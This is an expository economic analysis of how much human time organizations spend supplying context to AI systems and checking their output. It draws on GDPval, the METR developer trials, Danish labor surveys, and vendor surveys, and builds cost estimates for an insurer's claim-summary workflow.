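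OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) uses tasks collected from professionals in 44 occupations, such as lawyers, nurses and industrial engineers. On a set of 220 tasks, other professionals compared the models' work with a human expert's without being told which was which. The experts estimated that a task took them an average of 404 minutes. Software recorded an average review time of 109 minutes per result.

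Patwardhan and colleagues used these figures to estimate how long a task takes if a professional tries a model once, reviews the result and does the task by hand if it isn't good enough:

**Expected time = model's time + review time + (1 − w) × time to do the task by hand**

Here w is the chance that an expert prefers the model's work to the human version, which was 39 percent for GPT-5. The model took about 4.5 minutes, review takes 109 minutes, and a person needs 404 minutes to do the task, so the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. This is only 1.12 times as fast as working without AI, although the model alone was 90 times as fast as a person.

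| Model | Preferred to the human version | Speed with one try | Speed with repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.12× | 1.39× |

Professionals would have lost time by trying GPT-4o. At these review times, a model starts to save time once experts prefer its work in about 28 percent of cases.

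In the last column, the professional keeps asking for new versions until one is good enough. With GPT-5, that would take an average of 2.6 attempts and about 280 minutes of review. The professional's whole job would be checking output instead of doing the task by hand.

These models are now old, and a better one would change the result a lot. But even if experts accepted every first attempt, a task would still take about 113 minutes, nearly all of it spent on review. Unless review also became shorter, experts could work at most 3.6 times as fast as they do without AI.

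The calculation may understate the time savings because it assumes that a professional redoes every task on which the human version was better. Other experts rated only about 29 percent of GPT-5's losing work bad or catastrophic. If professionals redid only that part, at most 18 percent of all tasks, the expected time would fall to about 185 minutes, a 2.2-fold speedup. The calculation may also overstate the savings, because it leaves out the consequences of catastrophic mistakes and assumes that a reviewer always recognizes unusable work, although two experts agreed with each other only 71 percent of the time. The review times also come from benchmark graders, who had to justify their choices but were not responsible for the result.

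GDPval also leaves out most of the knowledge that makes checking necessary inside a company. Patwardhan and colleagues excluded tasks that depend on extensive tacit knowledge, and their instructions gave the models the full context. When they cut the instructions to 42 percent of their original length, GPT-5 did worse and had trouble inferring the missing context. In an ordinary office, someone has to spend time writing that context or correcting the work done without it.

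### Software developers with and without AI

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial at METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. Sixteen developers completed 246 real tasks on large software projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or prohibit AI use. Tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed, although the developers had expected it to reduce their time by 24 percent and afterward believed it had reduced it by 20 percent.

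In screen recordings of 44 tasks, developers using AI spent about 9 percent of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. On a task that would take two hours without AI, a 19 percent slowdown adds about 23 minutes, and checking, at 9 percent of the new total, takes about 13 minutes. Checking therefore took substantial time, but developers also spent time writing prompts, waiting for output and sitting idle, which offset the time they saved on writing code and looking things up.

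The developers accepted fewer than 44 percent of the model's suggestions. Three-quarters said they read every line of AI-generated code, and all said they had to modify it. One problem was that some of the necessary knowledge wasn't in any document. One developer said the model lacked the information that a particular line had to stay because of a "weird case of backwards compatibility," and that this was very hard to convey to it. In Collins's terms, this is relational knowledge, since the developer could describe the case once it came up. Writing down every such case in advance would have been a very large job for projects averaging over a million lines of code.

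AI slowed the developers down more on the tasks they knew best. This is a concern for companies that expect AI to save their most experienced people time, but the result applies to the tools of early 2025. A follow-up by METR (2026) began in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. With AI, the original developers took 18 percent less time and the new ones took 4 percent less. Both estimates are uncertain enough that AI may have slowed either group slightly.

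METR considers these numbers unreliable and believes the true savings were probably larger. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour, so the most enthusiastic users did not take part. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. Some also worked on something else while an agent ran, which made it hard to record how long either task took.

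Surveys avoid these problems, but respondents may misjudge how much AI helps them. A later survey, METR (2026), found that respondents typically thought AI had made them three times as fast and their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of added value, possibly because they remembered the earlier gap between what people believed and what was measured. People could misjudge their checking time in the same way, so recordings are better evidence than surveys for estimating c.

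### Checking as a new part of the job

The best large-scale evidence outside software comes from Denmark. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in late 2024 and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. The workers were in 11 occupations where chatbots are especially useful, including accounting, law and teaching.

About 8 percent of chatbot users had taken on entirely new tasks because of AI, rising to about 17 percent where employers promoted its use. Of these new tasks, 35 percent involved reviewing the quality of AI output or dealing with ethics and compliance. If each of these workers had one new task, checking was a new duty for at most 6 percent of chatbot users, even where employers promoted AI. Others may have checked AI output without thinking of it as a new task.

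People who did not use AI also did some of the checking. Among teachers who had never used a chatbot, 10 percent reported new work because of AI, mostly monitoring and responding to students' use of it. When a student saves two hours on an essay, a teacher may spend twenty minutes investigating it, and a record of the student's time would not include those minutes.

Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on earnings or recorded hours, and could rule out average changes larger than 2 percent. Most users said they used the time they saved for other tasks. The new duties seem to have replaced other work without lengthening the working day, though official records can miss unpaid overtime. The survey also predates the widespread use of agents, which produce far more output per user than chatbots do.

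If output grows enough, people can no longer read all of it. Most developers in METR's 2025 trial said they still read every line, but an engineer who spends half an hour a day reading new code would need 10 hours a day to read 20 times as much. Catalini and colleagues expect companies to respond by checking samples and running automated tests, so the share of work checked by a person falls as the volume rises.

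### When AI does the checking

Software already does part of the checking, and model graders can apply an expert's rubric for a few cents. On GDPval, an automatic grader agreed with human experts 66 percent of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71 percent of the time. AI checking may therefore be nearly as consistent as a second expert's opinion for finished documents with clear instructions. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human experts because the grader has other limitations.

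The comparison is less informative about work whose faults take years to appear. A grader can judge a finished document on the spot, but nobody can yet tell whether a claim approved today will turn out to be fraudulent. Agreement with experts also does not measure the penalty for shared blind spots, because a grader can agree with experts about most documents and still miss the same mistakes as the model it checks. To measure that penalty, researchers would have to compare how often human and AI checkers miss the mistakes a particular model makes.

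An insurer could get some of this information by combining the two kinds of checking. In the invented example from the start, people spent 15 minutes on each of 6,000 files, or 1,500 hours. Suppose an AI checker sends 20 percent of the files to a person, who also reviews a random 5 percent of the rest. That person would review 1,440 files, which would take 360 hours. If the agent and the checker both missed a mistake in 2 percent of the 4,800 files that the checker passed, there would be 96 bad decisions among them. The random sample would contain about five of these. Five is enough to warn the insurer of a problem, but the other 91 customers would still receive the wrong decision. If only an experienced adjuster would notice the mistakes, a less experienced reviewer might find none.

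### Whether novices still learn to check

A shortage of experienced reviewers could develop slowly, because people usually become experts by doing simpler work first. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) revises a 2025 model in which novices learn tacit skills by working beside experts. Each person is a novice in one period and an expert in the next, when they have the same skill level as the expert they worked for. Novices and machines share the routine work, and each expert needs several novices.

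Suppose one adjuster can produce work worth $100,000 a year and another $60,000. The better one needs four assistants, and the other cannot find any at an affordable wage. All four assistants learn from the better adjuster. Then AI takes over half the routine work, so each adjuster needs only two assistants. The better adjuster keeps two, and the other hires the remaining two. Output rises immediately because both adjusters are now working, and all four assistants still have jobs. But two of them now learn from the weaker adjuster, so the average skill of the next generation, measured by the value of a year's work, falls from $100,000 to $80,000.

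The assistants who had to move might have been willing to pay to stay, because better training would raise their later earnings. In Ide's model they cannot pay, because they have no savings and cannot borrow against a skill that no lender could repossess. They can offer only their labor, which AI has made less valuable. The early gain in output can therefore lead to slower growth and lower total income across generations.

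Automation can also have the opposite effect. If it saved the better adjuster enough supervision time to handle twice as many claims, that adjuster would again need four assistants, and nothing would be lost. Ide thinks the early evidence fits the harmful case better, but acknowledges that there is hardly any data on which experts young workers learn from.

The evidence on entry-level jobs is also mixed. Catalini and colleagues cite US research that found a 16 percent relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. Humlum and Vestergaard find a similar decline in Denmark, but it was no larger at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at others, so something else may have caused it. In Ide's model, though, steady employment would not show that graduates are being trained as well as before. A graduate who joins a smaller firm because the leading one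 is hiring fewer graduates still counts as employed, but may learn to check claims from someone who misses more of the fraud.

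## An estimate of what an organization spends

No statistical office records how many hours organizations spend putting expertise into a form that AI systems can use and then checking the results. The hours are spread over documentation, meetings, prompt writing, testing and review, and people do most of this work as part of another job. If an adjuster spends half an hour explaining an exception to the analyst who maintains a skill, payroll records that time as claims handling.

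Companies measure their use of computing much more closely. JetBrains, which makes tools for software developers, logs every call its engineers make to a coding agent. *The AI Era's Lines of Code* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) compares five weeks of these logs with the code that 404 engineers produced. Among weeks with similar numbers of code changes, the heaviest users consumed 39 to 240 times as many tokens as the lightest. Token counts are therefore a poor measure even of output. The logs also leave out the engineers' own time, which the researchers call "the larger cost."

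### Surveys that come close

For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners about how they maintain and test the AI agents they build. Of the practitioners surveyed, 86 had an agent in regular use or in a pilot. Of the 53 who described their prompts, 79 percent wrote them by hand, sometimes with a model's help, and only 9 percent used software to optimize them. Of the 31 who answered a question about evaluation, 74 percent relied on people to check the output. Every interviewed team that used a model to judge output also had people review some of it. Two of these teams sent experts the uncertain cases and a random sample of the rest.

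The researchers did not report how many hours any of this took. They recruited respondents largely through their own networks and events about agents, so the sample probably favors enthusiasts. Companies that sell AI, including Amazon and Google, supported the research with gifts, but they have little reason to want human checking to look common. The small number of answers is therefore a bigger concern than the funding. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) also describes people who evaluate AI products relying on human judgment.

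Surveys of office workers give hours, but software vendors paid for the main ones. Glean's *Workers Say AI Saves 11 Hours a Week* (2026) comes from a company that sells AI tools for searching and using company documents. Tech Newsday's *Survey shows workers spend up to 4.5 hours a week* (2026) describes a survey by Zapier, which sells automation software. Another survey comes from Workday, which sells human resources software. Quartz gives the sample size of Workday's survey, and Brightmine's *Employees waste 1.5 weeks a year 'correcting' AI output* gives the survey's estimate of weekly hours.

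| Sponsor | Sample | Work counted | Hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glean | 6,000 digital workers in three countries | Supplying context, checking, fixing, switching between tools | 6.4 |
| Zapier | more than 1,100 US users of AI at large companies | Revising or redoing AI output | up to 4.5 |
| Workday | 3,200 employees on three continents | Correcting, clarifying or rewriting AI output | 1 to 2 |

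Glean's figure is the highest partly because it covers the most kinds of work. Paul Leonardi, a co-author of the study, told the Miami Herald (*AI is cutting hours of office work*) that the time includes gathering the files and tacit knowledge a model needs. All three companies relied on workers' own estimates and sell products they can present as a remedy.

Glean's respondents spent 37 percent of their AI time on this work, which implies about 17 hours of AI use a week. *Firm Data on AI* (2026), an independent survey by Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, found far less use in a different group. Almost 6,000 executives at representative samples of firms in four countries used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. If they also spent 37 percent of that time supplying context and making corrections, that would be 33 minutes a week.

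Other large surveys measure different things. In *The Organizational Transmission of AI* (2026), Makridis, who works at Gallup, uses a Gallup panel of more than 30,000 US employees that records how often people use AI but not for how long. Workers surveyed for *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) reported how much AI had changed their weekly hours on each task, which gives a net figure. A worker who saves an hour of drafting but spends 20 minutes checking would report a saving of 40 minutes, and the survey would not record the checking.

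### Organization capital

Part of what this labor produces is what economists call organization capital. Babina's *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact* describes it as durable knowledge specific to one firm and embedded in its systems, processes, data and workflows. A company's tested fraud-referral skill would qualify. But companies usually record the wages of the people who wrote it as ordinary expenses, so the skill does not appear in the accounts as an asset with a cost.

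Babina, He and Jiang (2026), in *Canaries in the Gold Mine*, avoided this problem by estimating organization capital from workers' job descriptions. They linked recent productivity gains to AI-skilled jobs that build this kind of capital. Their data cover US public firms over 15 years, a much better sample than the vendors have. But a job description does not show how long anyone spent interviewing an adjuster, and the focus on AI-skilled jobs leaves out the adjuster, who does not hold one.

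Researchers from two Federal Reserve banks and Duke University surveyed nearly 750 corporate executives for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026). They found that the typical firm was adding little capital of its own as it adopted AI. They call this "renting intangible capital." A company's accounts show the rent, as a subscription or a computing bill, but not the hours that staff spend adapting the rented model to the company's work.

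### One workflow

No direct measurement is available, but the cost formula can show what the total depends on. Suppose a large insurer uses an AI agent to summarize 10,000 claims a year for three years, and a person checks every summary. In the table below, "measured" means that people recorded their hours on a real project, "inferred" means a calculation from some other published figure, and "assumed" means a guess.

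| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up (S) | 40 hours, assumed | 919 hours, measured | 2,800 hours, measured |
| Upkeep per year (U) | 40 hours, inferred | 80 hours, inferred | 330 hours, inferred |
| Checking per output (c) | 1 minute, inferred | 3 minutes, assumed | 15 minutes, assumed |
| **Total hours over three years** | **660** | **2,659** | **11,290** |

The middle figure for set-up comes from *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026). It is the time that twenty clinicians spent on rubrics for 823 medical cases, including their training, so a second project with the same people should take less time. The figure leaves out the time of the company's staff, who prepared the cases and ran the tests. The high figure comes from *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which reports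 more than 2,800 hours of work on 101 research questions and the criteria for grading the answers. Most of that paper's researchers worked at Scale AI, which sells such labor. Both projects produced tests for AI systems in other fields, so their hours are only a proxy for an insurer's set-up work.

**Upkeep.** A company has to retest its system whenever the model behind it is retired. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) reports that this happens roughly every 12 months at Verint, which sells customer-service software. Verint considered eleven models to replace the one in a question-answering product. Three people graded 146 answers together and had to agree on rules for marginal cases as they went. At an assumed five minutes per answer for each person, the grading took about 37 person-hours, which is the basis for the low figure.

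The other two upkeep figures come from the software company Tursio. Its first model change took a couple of months, and a more systematic method later cut this to a couple of weeks, according to *Prompt Migration* (2025). The table assumes one person worked full time on each change.

The amount of code changed is a poor measure of this labor. *When the Model Retires* (2026), a study of open-source applications, found that the median change of model affected two files and added 14 lines. For applications with agents, the median was 63 changed lines in five files. A developer could type either change in an afternoon, but would still have to find out whether the new model did the job as well as the old one.

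The estimate also leaves out routine changes to the company's own rules. If those changes took 3,100 hours a year, the lowest estimate for DEC's computer-configuration system, upkeep would exceed everything else in the middle column.

The low figure for checking comes from logs of people who used an AI tool to write cover letters when bidding for work. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) measured the time between generating a letter and submitting the bid. 68 percent of the weaker writers and 51 percent of the stronger ones averaged less than a minute. An insurer would probably want more care. Experts spent 109 minutes checking each result in OpenAI's benchmark, which is too long for a claim summary because the benchmark's tasks took a person nearly seven hours.

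Checking makes up more than half of the total in all three columns. In the middle column, if a check took less than about 2.3 minutes instead of the assumed three, set-up and upkeep together would take more time than checking.

### When checking overtakes set-up

At three minutes per output, checking has used as many hours as the 919-hour set-up after 18,380 outputs:

**919 hours × 60 ÷ 3 minutes = 18,380 outputs**

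The insurer would reach that number after about 22 months. The crossover comes much sooner or later if the checking time or the share of outputs checked changes:

| Minutes per check | All outputs checked | One in five checked | One in twenty checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55,140 | 275,700 | 1,102,800 |
| 3 | 18,380 | 91,900 | 367,600 |
| 15 | 3,676 | 18,380 | 73,520 |
| 109 | 506 | 2,529 | 10,117 |

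Verint's product handles 5.3 million chats a month. If every answer got a three-minute check, the crossover would come after about two and a half hours of operation. The checks would take 265,000 hours a month, the work of about 1,600 full-time employees. The product mainly serves contact-center staff while they talk to customers, so those staff presumably notice some of the wrong answers without anyone recording the time as checking.

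Checking fewer outputs saves hours but lets more mistakes through. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, argues for considering both and calculating a break-even cost per mistake. If the insurer checked one summary in five, it would save 1,200 hours over three years, worth $36,000 at $30 an hour. If reviewers would have caught a mistake in 1 percent of the 24,000 summaries they no longer read, 240 more mistakes would get through. The saving is worthwhile only if the average mistake costs less than $150, and a summary that hides a fraudulent claim could easily cost more.

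### Twelve workflows

Verint has more than a dozen products that use language models. An organization with twelve workflows like the insurer's would spend about 32,000 hours over three years at the middle values, or a little over five full-time jobs. The estimate ranges from about one full-time employee with every input at its low value to about 23 with every input at its high value. Twelve workflows are unlikely to all be at the same extreme, and an organization would probably get faster with experience, as Tursio did.

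In the next table, one input changes at a time while the others stay at their middle values. Each workflow produces 10,000 outputs a year. As in the first insurance example, set-up and upkeep cost $100 an hour and checking costs $30 an hour.

| Input changed | Range | Total hours | Total wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 32,000 | $1.9 million |
| Outputs a year per workflow | 1,000 to 100,000 | 16,000 to 194,000 | $1.4 to $6.8 million |
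| Minutes per check | 1 to 15 | 20,000 to 104,000 | $1.6 to $4.1 million |
| Set-up hours per workflow | 40 to 2,800 | 21,000 to 54,000 | $0.9 to $4.2 million |
| Share of outputs checked | 5% to 100% | 15,000 to 32,000 | $1.4 to $1.9 million |
| Upkeep hours a year per workflow | 40 to 330 | 30,000 to 41,000 | $1.8 to $2.8 million |

The number of outputs has the largest effect, but an organization can look that up. Of the inputs it may not know, checking time has the largest effect on hours, while set-up has a slightly larger effect on wages because experts do it. The wage ranking depends on finding good checkers for $30 an hour. If checking also needed someone who earned $100, the wage bill would vary by $8.4 million across the range of checking times. Timing reviews is therefore a good place for an organization to start, since a hundred three-minute reviews take five hours and reviewers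 would do that work anyway.

These totals cover only planned workflows, and everyday use of chatbots may take more time. Workday estimates that a highly engaged employee spends 1.5 weeks a year, or about 60 hours, on corrections. For 500 such employees, that is 30,000 hours a year, nearly three times the middle estimate for the twelve workflows. Glean's figure of 6.4 hours a week would bring the total to about 154,000 hours over 48 working weeks. Even if both vendors exaggerate, an organization that counts only its official AI projects could miss most of the labor.

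### Hours per rule, label, rubric and skill

The methods used since the 1980s can also be compared by the time each unit of codified knowledge took:

| Method | Unit | Hours per unit | Whole project | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | One rule for repairing circuit boards | 2.5 | 670 hours | d'Agapeyeff and Hawkins |
| Labels | One doctor's grade for one retina photograph | 0.017 (1 minute) | 8,800 hours | Calculated for the 528,000 grades collected by Gulshan and colleagues |
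| Rubrics | One clinician's accepted rubric for one case | 0.3 (17.7 minutes) | 919 hours | Shah and colleagues |
| Skills | One first working skill | 0.25 to 0.5 | no published total | Anthropic's *The Complete Guide to Building Skill for Claude* |

A label covers one photograph and a rubric covers one case, while a rule or a skill covers a whole type of case, so the methods can't be ranked by hours per unit. The project totals are somewhat easier to compare, though the projects also produced different things: a repair adviser for apprentices, training data for a medical system, and a test for a note-writing program.

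Even units with the same name can take different amounts of work. Sharma and colleagues' project took about 1.1 hours per criterion, while the clinicians, whose rubrics typically had five criteria, took roughly 3.5 minutes per criterion. Three people worked on each of Sharma's research questions, and they wrote the questions as well as the criteria. They wrote every criterion without help from a model, whereas the clinicians could start from a draft.

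The figure for skills is the weakest in the table. It is Anthropic's own estimate of how long a user needs to build and test a first skill with its software, and it presumably assumes the user already knows the procedure. The organizers of the skills benchmark by Li and colleagues spent at least 30 minutes just reviewing each submitted task that passed their automatic checks, but they did not report how long the skills took to write.
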